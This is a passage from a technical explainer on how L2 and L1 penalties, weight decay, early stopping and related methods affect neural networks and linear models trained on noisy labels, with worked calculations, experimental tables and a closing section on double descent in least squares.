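In the earlier cluster example with 40% of the labels flipped, the average label of a +1 cluster (0.2) lies in a strong direction, and the wrong labels' deviations from it (−1.2) lie in weak ones. With λ = 10, ridge regression predicts 0.91 × 0.2 − 0.09 × 1.2 = 0.07 on average for the wrongly labelled examples, which has the correct sign. With λ = 1 it predicts −0.40, so it has memorised the errors. The average prediction changes sign at λ = 5.3.

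Early stopping at time t fits a share 1 − e^(−ts²) of each direction, where s is the direction's singular value. Its effect is most like that of an L2 penalty of strength λ when t is about 1/λ.

| Strength of direction, s² | Share fitted by ridge, λ = 10 | Share fitted by stopping at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% |

Ridge separates strong directions from weak ones less sharply than early stopping does. Stopping at t = 0.05 fitted 4.9% of the target along the weak directions and 99.3% along the strong ones. Ridge needs λ = 19.5 to match that 4.9%, and it then fits only 84% along the strong directions. The missing 16% is an error if the targets are numbers, but shrinking all the strong directions equally does no harm if only the sign of the prediction matters.

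### When the penalty also removes signal

The filter depends only on s, so it suppresses a true pattern as much as a label error of the same strength. Suppose that one of the clusters labelled +1 contains three unusual images whose true label is −1, and that the features they share form a direction with s² = 3. Their labels lie about 2 below the cluster's average of 1. Ridge regression classifies them correctly only if

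2 × 3/(3 + λ) > 100/(100 + λ)

which requires λ < 3.2. Random label flips shrink both sides by the same factor on average, so the limit stays the same at every noise rate below 50%.

The λ needed to stop the network from fitting wrong labels rises with the noise rate. It is 1.3 when 10% of the labels are wrong, 1.7 at 20% and 5.3 at 40%. At 20% noise, λ = 2.5 is therefore large enough, and the network still fits the three unusual images. At 40%, any λ large enough to reject the wrong labels also prevents the network from fitting those images.

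An L2 penalty helps less when the labels are clean. Zhang and colleagues fitted the correct MNIST labels exactly with a kernel method, which is linear in a transformed version of the inputs, and reached 1.2% test error. Adding an L2 penalty did not improve this result. On CIFAR-10, using features from a convolutional network with random filters, the penalty reduced test error from 17% to 15%.

### What weight decay did in networks

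Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels with and without weight decay, then tested whether networks with weight decay could fit random labels. The networks included AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and a version of Inception without batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs within each batch to a standard mean and spread. The table gives results without data augmentation, which alters the training images to add variety.

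| Network | Test accuracy without decay | Test accuracy with decay | Training accuracy on random labels with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.8% | 86.0% | 100% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 82.0% | 83.0% | – |
| AlexNet | 76.1% | 77.4% | Failed to converge |
| Dense, three hidden layers | 52.4% | 53.4% | 100% |
| Dense, one hidden layer | 50.5% | 50.4% | 99.2% |

Weight decay changed test accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, much less than the differences between architectures. Randomly cropping the images raised Inception's accuracy by about three points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error".

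AlexNet is the exception in the last column. With weight decay it still fitted all the correct labels but could not fit random ones, so in this network the penalty prevented memorising without preventing learning. The experiment does not show what would happen with a mixture of correct and wrong labels, where the correct ones would help training start.

Weight decay had a larger effect on ImageNet. Without data augmentation, it raised Inception's test accuracy on correct labels from 59.8% to 67.2%. On random labels, it lowered training accuracy from 95.2% to 87.8%. The network therefore fitted about 95,000 fewer random labels with the penalty, but it still fitted more than 1.1 million.

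These experiments used either entirely correct or entirely random labels, with standard penalty strengths. In *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) tuned the penalty strength on a validation set and trained a dense network with four hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST with 80% of the labels wrong. A network that learned the digits and memorised nothing would match 20% of the noisy training labels. With tuned weight decay, the network quickly matched more than 20% of them and generalised poorly. Tuned dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not prevent memorisation either.

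In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) tuned the penalty strength separately at each noise rate, using clean validation labels, which practitioners often lack. They trained a dense network with 15 million parameters and a recurrent network that reads each image row by row, both on 3,000 MNIST images for 60 epochs. The table shows clean test accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five draws of the label errors.

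| Labels replaced | Dense, no decay | Dense, L2 decay | Recurrent, no decay | Recurrent, L2 decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| 25% | 79.5% | 77.9% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| 40% | 65.3% | 67.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| 60% | 45.7% | 45.8% | 51.7% | 51.2% |

Tuned weight decay changed accuracy by less than two points in every case, and usually by less than the variation between draws. Where it did slightly worse than no decay, the tuning had probably chosen a strength because of chance differences. A badly chosen strength is therefore unlikely to explain why weight decay failed, at least in these networks. In the same experiment, a penalty that acts like L1 on the singular values of each weight matrix raised the dense network's accuracy at 60% noise by almost 18 points, so memorisation was not inevitable.

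### Why memorising costs so little

A rough calculation shows how weak a typical penalty is. With 40% uniform noise over the wrong classes, the best prediction without memorising gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and each other class 0.044. The average cross-entropy is then

0.6 × ln(1/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(9/0.4) = 1.55

A network can reduce its training loss almost to zero by memorising every label. With λ = 0.0001, the strength that Baygorrea and Gomes used, the L2 penalty is 0.00005 × Σw², where Σw² is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty cancels the drop in loss, which is about 1.55, only if memorising raises that sum by about 31,000.

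In a network the size of theirs, that sum of squared weights means a typical weight of about 0.22. With PyTorch's default initialisation, the sum starts at about 345 and the typical weight at 0.02. The weights would then have to grow about tenfold before the penalty outweighed the benefit of memorising.

In *Understanding Generalization of Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, Hu, Li and Yu (2019) found that very wide networks fitted noisy labels even though their weights stayed close to their starting values. The weights moved further with noise than without it, as Li and colleagues' theory predicts, but the distance was still much smaller than the size of the initial weights.

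Harutyunyan and colleagues approach the same problem by considering how much information about random label errors a network must store in its weights to reproduce them. With 80% of the labels wrong, a network that stores nothing about the errors gets at least 80% of the noisy training labels wrong. If it stores one bit per example, it still gets at least 40.5% wrong. Reproducing every label takes 3.26 bits per example, or about 195,000 bits for all 60,000 MNIST images. Their network has about 1.2 million parameters, so this is only about one bit for every six parameters.

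An L2 penalty limits the size of the weights but not the information in them. Halving every weight, for example, loses no information, because doubling them recovers the original values. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore proposed training with gradients that a second network predicts without seeing the labels. This method kept training accuracy near 20% in the MNIST experiment.

### What a stronger penalty costs

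Raising λ gradually removes weak patterns in a linear model, but in a deep network it can also stop learning altogether. If every weight in a three-layer network without biases is multiplied by a small number α, the outputs shrink by a factor of α³. To a first approximation, so does any improvement in the loss over assigning every class equal probability. The penalty shrinks only by a factor of α². When the weights are small enough, the penalty therefore outweighs any improvement in the loss, and gradient descent drives the weights towards zero, so the network gives every image the same prediction.

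AlexNet's failure to fit random labels may have a similar cause. Random labels have no shared pattern to learn, so the loss is slow to start falling, and weight decay can shrink the weights in the meantime. With correct labels, the data loss produces a strong, consistent gradient from the start. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, AlexNet failed to start training rather than resisting wrong labels, and the same penalty might not prevent memorisation once correct labels had started the process.

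### Shrinking weights without changing decisions

A ReLU network without biases predicts the same classes when all its weights shrink by the same factor. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so scaling the weights of all L layers by α multiplies every output by α^L, and the largest output stays the largest. For example, halving the weights of a three-layer network divides its outputs by eight. This moves the softmax probabilities closer to uniform but leaves every predicted class unchanged, including any wrong labels the network has memorised.

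An L2 penalty can therefore change decisions only in combination with the loss. As the outputs shrink, the loss on the training examples rises, and its gradient restores some weights faster than others. In the ridge example, it restored weights along the strong directions faster. In a network, it restores the weights that fit shared patterns faster, but if the penalty is weak, it can also maintain the weights that fit the memorised labels.

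Normalisation layers further weaken the connection between weight size and complexity. Scaling the weights that feed a normalisation layer leaves the network's function unchanged, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gradient g is then perpendicular to the weight vector w, and its length is proportional to 1/‖w‖. A step with learning rate η turns w by an angle of about η‖g‖/‖w‖, which is proportional to η/‖w‖². Only the direction of w matters, so η/‖w‖² acts as the effective learning rate.

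Each gradient step adds η²‖g‖² to the squared length of w, and weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². When the two balance,

η‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ)

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the weight vector turns by about 0.01 radians per step. Quadrupling λ doubles the angle. Weight decay here sets how fast the weights turn but does not limit the functions the network can represent. Without it, the weights grow and the turning slows. Andriianov and colleagues cite several earlier analyses in which the benefits of weight decay came partly from such changes in training, not only from smaller weights.

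Normalisation cannot fully explain why weight decay had so little effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Weight decay changed test accuracy by only one percentage point in the version of Inception without batch normalisation, and their dense networks fitted random labels even with weight decay.

### How Adam changes the strength

Under Adam, the same λ can shrink weights by very different amounts, depending on whether it multiplies an L2 term in the loss or sets decoupled decay, the form that AdamW uses. Adam divides each weight's update by r, a running measure of its gradient size. This division applies to the L2 term, which therefore shrinks a weight w by about ηλw/r per step, where η is the learning rate. It doesn't apply to decoupled decay, which shrinks w by ηλw.

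The L2 penalty is 100 times as strong as decoupled decay when r is 0.01 and 10,000 times as strong when r is 0.0001. It therefore acts most strongly on weights with small gradients, and it strengthens late in training as the data gradients shrink. Its effect is limited to about η per step when the penalty dominates the gradient.

Baygorrea and Gomes used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Decoupled decay with these settings would shrink the weights by one part in ten million per step, or only 0.5% over all 47,000 steps of a run. The network's predictions remained noticeably less confident with decay than without it, which suggests that the decay was applied as an L2 penalty. Test accuracy still fell almost as far from its peak as it did without decay.

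Decoupled L2 decay gives almost the same result whether it shrinks the weights from before or after the gradient step. Andriianov and colleagues show that the two results differ by η²λ times the optimiser's step direction, which is tiny at normal learning rates.

### Pulling the weights towards their starting values

Since fitting wrong labels moves the weights further from their starting values, a penalty on that distance targets memorisation more directly. Hu and colleagues minimise

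½Σ(f(xᵢ) − ŷᵢ)² + (λ²/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

where f is the network's output, ŷᵢ is the noisy label, θ is the list of all weights and θ₀ is their starting values. In a very wide network the weights move so little that the output is almost linear in θ − θ₀. The penalty then has the same effect as in ridge regression. If the initial output is zero, a fully trained network fits the share s²/(s² + λ²) of each direction of its kernel, the similarity function that its initial gradients define. An ordinary L2 penalty pulls the weights towards zero instead, away from the point around which this approximation holds.

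Hu and colleagues found a second way to get the same result. They gave each training example its own trainable number bᵢ, trained f(xᵢ) + λbᵢ to match the noisy label, and discarded the bᵢ at test time. In a very wide network, gradient descent moves the weights exactly as it does with the distance penalty. The network fits the share s²/(s² + λ²) of each direction, and the bᵢ fit the rest. With λ² = 10, the bᵢ fit 91% of a weak direction with s² = 1 but only 9% of a strong one with s² = 100. The combined model fits every noisy label, but discarding the bᵢ removes most of the memorised errors.

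For two classes labelled +1 and −1, with a fraction p < ½ of the labels flipped at random, Hu and colleagues proved that the test error on correct labels is with high probability at most

(λ + O(1))/(2(1 − 2p)) × √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) + O(1/λ)/(1 − 2p)

plus terms that vanish as the number of examples n grows. Here y lists the *true* labels, K contains the kernel's similarity for every pair of training inputs, and O(·) hides constant factors. The proof assumes a very wide network with near-zero initial output and a kernel of bounded average size.

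yᵀK⁻¹y is the sum of (u·y)²/s² over all directions, so it is small when the true labels lie in strong ones. In the cluster example it is 1,000/100 = 10, and the square root in the bound is 0.1. The bound's main strength is that it contains only the true labels. If it contained the noisy labels instead, with 40% flipped, the square root would rise to about 0.98 and the bound would be useless.

Increasing λ raises the first term and lowers the second. If each cluster in the example gains more data points, its direction becomes stronger and yᵀK⁻¹y stays at 10. Choosing λ = n^(1/4) then makes both terms shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), so the error tends to zero despite the noise. This rate is slow, and at 40% noise the factor 1/(1 − 2p) multiplies both terms by five. The bound shows that learning is possible with enough data, but it gives no useful figure for a training set of 1,000 examples.

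Hu and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell fives from eights on 1,000 MNIST images. Both methods prevented the overfitting that occurs with ordinary gradient descent and matched early stopping at a range of noise rates. However, Hu and colleagues report the best test accuracy from a search over λ, which makes the methods look somewhat better than they would if λ had been chosen on separate data.

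Hu and colleagues also trained a convolutional network to tell CIFAR-10 aeroplanes from automobiles with 20% of the labels flipped. The extra-variable method beat early stopping by one point and also beat the distance penalty, although the two methods are equivalent in theory. The weights moved further under the distance penalty, and they suspect that networks of realistic width depart from the linear approximation.

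### Starting from pretrained weights

A distance penalty can help more when the starting weights already encode useful features. Andriianov and colleagues tested one on BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter language model pretrained on large amounts of text. They fine-tuned the last four of its twelve blocks to classify texts and penalised the squared distance of the weight matrices from their pretrained values, a method called L2-SP. The table gives clean test accuracy after 25 epochs.

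| Dataset | 10% noise, no penalty | 10% noise, L2-SP | 60% noise, no penalty | 60% noise, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 classes | 88.5% | 89.6% | 44.1% | 78.4% |
| DBpedia, 14 classes | 98.0% | 98.7% | 73.7% | 96.7% |
| Yahoo Answers, 10 classes | 66.9% | 69.1% | 41.0% | 61.3% |
| Yelp reviews, 5 classes | 51.9% | 52.9% | 29.8% | 38.6% |

At 60% noise the penalty raised accuracy by 9 to 34 points, whereas ordinary L2 decay had barely raised it on MNIST. Andriianov and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength at 60% noise and used the same strength at all noise rates, so the gains at 10% did not require separate tuning.

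A likely explanation is that separating news topics requires only a small change to the pretrained weights, while memorising thousands of wrong labels requires a larger one. The comparison with MNIST does not isolate the effect of pulling weights towards their pretrained values rather than towards zero, because the data, architecture and starting weights also differ. Measuring how much of the gain comes from this choice would require a run of BERT with ordinary decay towards zero.

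### Letting the strength follow the gradient

Another variant still pulls the weights towards zero but changes λ during training. In 2022, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani proposed adaptive weight decay, which makes λ proportional to ‖g‖/‖w‖, where g is the gradient of the data loss. They reported that the method produces smaller weights and that these help limit overfitting to label noise.

In its simplest form, the method sets λ = c‖g‖/‖w‖, so the pull of the decay always has length c‖g‖. Under gradient flow, the data loss L then changes at the rate

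dL/dt = −‖g‖² − λ g·w ≤ −(1 − c)‖g‖²

If c is below one, the training loss keeps falling as long as the gradient is not zero. Unlike a fixed λ, this adaptive rule cannot halt training at a point where the decay and the data gradient cancel, as they do in ridge regression. If it protects against fitting wrong labels, it must do so by changing which weights the network reaches or by slowing memorisation until training ends.

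## How does an L1 penalty differ, and when does L2 act like L1?

An L2 penalty shrinks weak directions but never removes them completely, whereas an L1 penalty can set weights to exactly zero.

### Soft thresholding

Consider a single weight a, and let b be the value that fits the data best. With an L1 penalty, training minimises

½(b − a)² + λ|a|

For positive a the slope is a − b + λ, which reaches zero at a = b − λ. That solution is positive only if b > λ. By the same reasoning, a negative solution a = b + λ exists only if b < −λ. When b lies between −λ and λ, the loss rises on both sides of zero, so the minimum is at a = 0. In one formula,

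a = sign(b) × max(|b| − λ, 0)

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. The L2 penalty instead gives a = b/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the two penalties change three example weights as follows.

| Weight without penalty | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

L2 halves all three weights, while L1 deletes the smallest and takes only a fifth off the largest.

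In a linear model with many weights, L1 soft-thresholds each weight separately if the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale. Otherwise there is no such simple formula, and the result depends on the choice of features. L1 acts on the individual weights, whereas L2 filters the singular directions of the data, whichever features describe them.

### When sparsity removes label errors

Random label errors are not tied to any particular feature, so a linear model needs many small weights to fit them, while the true pattern may need only a few large ones. Suppose a linear model is trained on 1,000 examples with 1,000 uncorrelated features of equal strength, and the label errors add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each fitted weight. Without a penalty, the model fits every label. The table gives the expected squared error, summed over all the weights, for two true patterns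 of the same total strength.

| True weights | No penalty | L2, λ = 1 | L1, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of size 10, the rest zero | 1,000 | 500 | 61 |
| All 1,000 of size 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 910 |

In both rows, λ = 1 is the best strength for L2. It halves the signal and the noise alike, because every feature is equally strong. With the sparse pattern, L1 sets about 945 of the 990 irrelevant weights to zero and shrinks each of the ten that matter by 2. With the dense pattern, the true weights are as small as the noise, so L1 removes both, and even with the best λ its error is about 700.

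L1 also needs less data when the pattern is sparse. Ng showed in 2004 that the number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of features under L1, but in proportion to the number of features under L2, as Karpel, Evron and colleagues note in *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (2026). Going from 100 features to 10,000 therefore doubles the requirement under L1 and multiplies it by 100 under L2.

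Too strong an L1 penalty stops learning. In the linear model, every weight is zero once λ exceeds the largest correlation between a feature and the labels. If 40% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random, correlations with the true pattern fall to a fifth on average, so a much smaller λ is enough to remove the pattern. Learning stops even more easily in networks with several layers. With two layers under L1, or three under L2, the penalty outweighs any improvement in the loss once the weights are small enough. L1 needs only two layers because its penalty shrinks in proportion to the weights, which is slower than the improvement shrinks.

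Sparsity also seems to have a useful range. *SAFE* (2025) trained a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25% of the labels corrupted, using a method called ADMM to force a chosen share of the weights to zero. Accuracy fell as that share increased to 80%, then rose to 79% with 90% of the weights at zero, and dropped to 77% with 95% at zero. ADMM fixes the number of zeros directly, so this experiment tests sparsity rather than the L1 penalty.

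### How an L2 penalty turns into an L1 penalty

L2 can produce sparsity too, if several weights multiply together to form one effective weight. Let w = uv, and put an L2 penalty on u and v. Since (|u| − |v|)² cannot be negative,

u² + v² ≥ 2|uv| = 2|w|

with equality when |u| = |v|. Training can choose any u and v with the right product, so the cheapest way to obtain w costs 2|w|. The usual L2 term (λ/2)(u² + v²) then becomes λ|w|, which is exactly an L1 penalty on w.

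For a product of L factors, the average of their squares is at least the geometric mean of those squares, |w|^(2/L). The smallest possible sum of squares is therefore

L|w|^(2/L)

When each weight is a product of factors and the L2 penalty applies to those factors, using more factors penalises small weights more heavily relative to large ones. Suppose a model can use either one weight of 1 or 100 weights of 0.01, which have the same total. Splitting the weight lowers an ordinary L2 penalty from 1 to 0.01. With two factors per weight, the penalty is 2 either way, and with three it rises from 3 to about 14.

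Kolb, Weber and colleagues proved in *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) that the two ways of writing the problem have the same local and global minima in any network. They credit the two-factor version to Hoff, who used it for linear models in 2017, and to Ziyin and Wang, who extended it to neural networks in 2023.

Factorising the weights has an advantage over adding an L1 penalty directly. The L1 term moves a weight by ηλ at every step, so a weight close to zero jumps back and forth across zero without settling. In Kolb and colleagues' experiments, ordinary SGD with an L1 penalty gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than factorised weights, even after they deleted the smallest weights at the end. An experiment that adds L1 to the loss and trains with SGD may therefore understate how well the penalty can work.

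The equivalence holds at a minimum of the penalised loss, and training may end long before reaching one. Under gradient flow, the data loss changes u² and v² equally, so only the penalty changes their difference, which decays as e^(−2λt). With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, shrinking the difference to 37% of its initial value takes 50,000 steps, more than a full run of Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST network. Kolb and colleagues report that noise from random batches also pushes the factors towards balance, and that a large learning rate helps. A small dense network they trained with four factors per weight and too low a learning rate did not become sparse, though it generalised as well as a network with 99.4% of its weights at zero.

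### Weight decay and the number of neurons

Ordinary ReLU networks already contain such products. A hidden unit, or neuron, in a two-layer network contributes v ReLU(w·x − b) to the output. Multiplying w and b by a positive number γ and dividing v by γ leaves this contribution unchanged. If the penalty covers w and v but not b, the cheapest choice of γ makes ‖w‖ = |v|, and the L2 term becomes

(λ/2) Σ(‖wₖ‖² + vₖ²) = λ Σ‖wₖ‖|vₖ|

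where the sums run over all neurons. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, explain that this is an L1 penalty in disguise. Rescaling each neuron so that ‖wₖ‖ = 1 leaves λΣ|vₖ|, which favours solutions with few active neurons. The input weights of an active neuron need not be sparse. An early form of the result appeared in 1998, but it became widely known only after researchers rediscovered it in 2015. The same balance between input and output weights holds at a minimum for every ReLU unit in a deeper network. *PathProx* (2022) uses it to build a training algorithm that works with the products of norms directly.

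For a network with a single number as input, Parhi and Nowak show that Σ‖wₖ‖|vₖ| equals the total change in the slope of the network's output. We can use this to calculate how much memorising one wrong label adds to the sum. Suppose the training inputs lie 0.1 apart and the labels are −1 to the left of some point and +1 to the right. To cross this boundary, the output must rise by 2 over a distance of 0.1, so its slope goes from 0 to 20 and back to 0, a total change of 40. If one label deep inside the right-hand region is wrong, the output must fall to −1 and return, so its slope goes from 0 to −20, then to 20, then to 0, a total change of 80. The isolated error therefore adds twice as much to the sum as the true boundary does, and halving the spacing doubles both amounts.

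The penalty therefore discourages memorising, but at the usual strengths it was too weak to prevent it in the larger networks of the previous section. Those networks still fit the wrong labels, and the L1-like preference only influences which of the many possible fits training favours.

### Fitting every label with the smallest L1 norm

To isolate that preference, theorists study a linear model that fits every training label exactly and has the smallest possible Σ|w| among all the models that do. In *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021) analysed this model with n training examples and d features, where d is much larger than n. The features are independent standard normal numbers. Each target is a linear function of a few of them plus random noise of variance σ². With high probability, the squared error of the weights, which equals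 the extra squared error on new predictions, is

σ²/log(d/n)

up to a correction of order σ²/log(d/n)^(3/2). The result requires the number of relevant features to be small compared with n, and d to grow faster than n but not exponentially.

The error tends to zero as d/n grows, which disproved a published conjecture, but it falls very slowly. With 400 examples, the error is about 0.26σ² at 20,000 features, and halving it takes a million features.

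The model with the smallest L2 norm has the opposite weakness. The next table compares the L1 and L2 models for 400 examples and 20,000 features, using the formula above for L1 and the standard formula for L2. The true pattern is either absent or consists of a single weight of 1.

| Case | Error, smallest L1 norm | Error, smallest L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern without noise | 0 | 0.98 |
| Noise without a pattern, σ² = 1 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
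| Both | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The L2 solution spreads the fit across all 20,000 weights. This makes the fitted noise almost harmless, but it also shrinks the true weight to about 2% of its size. The L1 solution uses at most 400 non-zero weights. If there is no noise, it recovers a sparse pattern exactly, but with noise it must fit all the label errors with those few weights, which have to be larger. Sparsity therefore concentrates the label errors here, whereas in the earlier example it removed them because the model could leave them unfitted.

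A norm between L1 and L2 can do better than either. In *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) studied models that fit every label with the smallest Σ|w|^p, for p between 1 and 2. If d grows as a suitable power of n, a well-chosen p gives an error that falls almost as fast as 1/n. Going from 100 to 10,000 examples then cuts the error nearly a hundredfold, while the error halves with p = 1 and stays roughly constant with p = 2.

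Donhauser and colleagues proved a similar result for classification, where the noise can be randomly flipped labels. They also tested classifiers on a leukaemia dataset with 7,070 features and 72 examples, training on 65 at a time. With the original labels, p = 1 gave the lowest test error. After they flipped some training labels at random, the best p was between 1 and 2. For noisy data, they nonetheless recommend penalised models that do not fit every label. For linear regression with a sparse pattern, a tuned L1 penalty gives an error of order σ²k log(d)/n, where k is the number of relevant features. With one relevant feature, 400 examples and 20,000 features, that is 0.025σ² up to a constant factor, compared with 0.26σ² for the solution that fits every example with the smallest L1 norm.

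### An L1 penalty on singular values

The factorisation identity also holds for matrices. If a weight matrix W is a product of two matrices, the smallest possible sum of their squared entries is twice W's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Andriianov and colleagues point out that attention layers in transformers contain such products, so ordinary L2 decay can make these products low-rank, with only a few nonzero singular values.

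Their spectral weight decay applies this penalty directly to every weight matrix. After each optimiser step, it subtracts ηλ from every singular value, whereas L2 decay multiplies each one by 1 − ηλ. A singular value smaller than ηλ can overshoot zero, so the method only approximates soft thresholding and does not always produce exact zeros.

Low rank and sparsity are different properties. A matrix filled with ones has one non-zero singular value but no zero entries, while the identity matrix is mostly zeros and has full rank. Spectral decay limits how many independent directions a layer can respond in, without favouring any particular input or neuron.

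Andriianov and colleagues compared spectral decay with L2 decay in the MNIST and BERT experiments of the previous section. The table shows clean test accuracy at the end of training with spectral decay, and the gain over L2 in percentage points. For BERT, the comparison is with L2-SP, and both penalties act on the change from the pretrained weights.

| Model and data | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 40% replaced | 60% replaced |
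|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, MNIST | 88.0% (+1.1) | 81.2% (+3.3) | 75.0% (+7.9) | 63.6% (+17.8) |
| Recurrent, MNIST | 94.1% (+3.0) | 90.0% (+7.0) | 81.4% (+8.7) | 65.6% (+14.4) |
| BERT, AG News | 90.6% (+0.9) | 89.8% (+1.2) | 88.6% (+1.9) | 81.1% (+2.7) |
| BERT, DBpedia | 98.9% (+0.1) | 98.7% (+0.2) | 98.6% (+0.5) | 97.9% (+1.2) |
| BERT, Yahoo Answers | 70.9% (+1.9) | 70.3% (+2.2) | 69.2% (+2.7) | 65.9% (+4.6) |
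| BERT, Yelp reviews | 54.4% (+1.5) | 53.1% (+1.6) | 50.9% (+2.3) | 42.8% (+4.2) |

The largest gain, 17.78 points, came from the dense network at 60% noise. The networks with spectral decay also memorised fewer wrong labels, probably because separating ten digits takes few directions, while fitting more than a thousand unrelated errors takes many. The gains on BERT are smaller, partly because L2-SP had already prevented most of the damage.

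At 10% noise, the dense network's average accuracy and its spread over the five runs are the same with spectral decay as with no decay, to two decimal places. Tuning had probably chosen a strength at or near zero, so the 1.1-point gain over L2 more likely reflects a poor choice of L2 strength than a benefit of low rank. Anyone with the clean labels needed for this tuning could instead use them to decide when to stop training early, and the experiment does not show which would work better.

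### Direct comparisons are rare

Few experiments compare ordinary L1 and L2 penalties on the same network with the same fixed label errors. Arpit and colleagues tested six regularisation methods on CIFAR-10, measuring how well each reduced the fit to random labels without lowering accuracy on real ones. Dropout did best, especially when combined with training on images slightly altered to fool the network. The six methods included weight decay but not L1. Baygorrea and Gomes also tested weight decay without L1, and Andriianov and colleagues did not include an L1 penalty on individual weights. A fair test would tune both penalties separately at each noise rate and use an optimiser that can set weights exactly to zero.

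The closest comparison comes from Karpel and colleagues, who study a linear classifier that learns tasks one after another. The tasks share the same true weights, and labels flip at random with a fixed probability below one half. Each penalty pulls the weights towards their values after the previous task. For a fixed number of tasks, the excess test loss under L1 shrinks in proportion to s log(1/s), where s is the share of true weights that are not zero. Reducing s from 10% to 1% therefore cuts the excess loss about fivefold. In their simulations, the excess loss under L2 stayed roughly the same at every level of sparsity.

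Over many tasks the ranking reverses, and L2 does better than L1. With the best fixed λ, the excess loss under L2 falls in proportion to log(T)/T after T tasks, while under L1 it cannot fall faster than 1/log²(T). Between 100 and 10,000 tasks, the L2 rate shrinks by a factor of 50 and the L1 bound by a factor of 4. Karpel and colleagues therefore propose a modified L1 penalty that is smaller for weights that keep the sign they had after the previous task. It did better than both standard penalties over moderate numbers of tasks when the true pattern was sparse enough.

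## Why can test error fall, rise and fall again?

Weight penalties and early stopping both keep a model from fitting its training labels too closely. Without such limits, test error can show double descent as a model gains parameters, peaking near the size at which the model can just fit every label. Linear regression has the same peak, and we can calculate its height exactly.

### The peak in least squares

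Suppose each input x has d features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Its target is y = x·β + ε, where β is the vector of true weights and ε is random noise with variance σ². We fit weights β̂ to n examples by least squares. Since the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the expected squared error on a new noise-free target is ‖β̂ − β‖².

With fewer features than examples, the fitted weights differ from the true ones only because of the noise:

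β̂ − β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

The expected squared length of this difference is σ² times the expected sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. Each feature's entry is 1/r, where r is the squared length of the part of that feature's column that the other d − 1 columns cannot reproduce. The column holds n independent numbers and the other columns take up d − 1 directions, so r is a sum of n − d + 1 squared standard normal numbers. The average of 1/r is then 1/(n − d − 1), and adding up all d features gives

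error from noise = σ²d/(n − d − 1), for d < n − 1

With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit every target. Gradient descent from zero finds the set with the smallest L2 norm. The calculation is the same with examples and features exchanged, so

error from noise = σ²n/(d − n − 1), for d > n + 1

The model now also misses part of the signal, because the smallest-norm weights lie in the n directions that the training inputs span, and on average these directions contain only a share n/d of ‖β‖². The table shows both errors for 100 examples.

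| Features, d | Error from noise | Error from missing signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02σ² | 0 |
| 90 | 10σ² | 0 |
| 98 | 98σ² | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1σ² | 0.09‖β‖² |
| 200 | 1.01σ² | 0.50‖β‖² |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | 0.90‖β‖² |

When d is within one of n, the expected error is infinite. Just below that range, there is almost no spare data to separate the features' effects, so small errors in the targets cause huge errors in the weights. Far above it, the fitted noise can spread thinly over many weights.

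Breiman and Freedman derived the formula for d ≤ n in 1983. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proved the exact result on both sides of the peak. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) analysed the limit of large n and d, including cases where the features are correlated or come from a random network layer. The peak was known before 2019. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) credits the first theoretical results to work that Opper and colleagues published in 1990.

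### When the larger model is better

The second descent in the table does not produce a useful model. If σ² and ‖β‖² are both 1, the total error at 1,000 features is 1.01, slightly worse than the error of 1 from a model that always predicts zero. Hastie and colleagues show that in this setting the lowest error always occurs below the threshold.

The result can change when the smaller models lack relevant features. The omitted features then act as extra noise, and adding them reduces that noise. Belkin and colleagues give an example with 40 training examples, 100 relevant features, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. The model uses a subset of the features, chosen either at random or in order of usefulness. In the second case, the squared true weights shrink in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their formula gives these errors on new, noisy targets.

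| Features used | Random selection | Most useful first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.94 |
| 42 | 25.4 | 2.03 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

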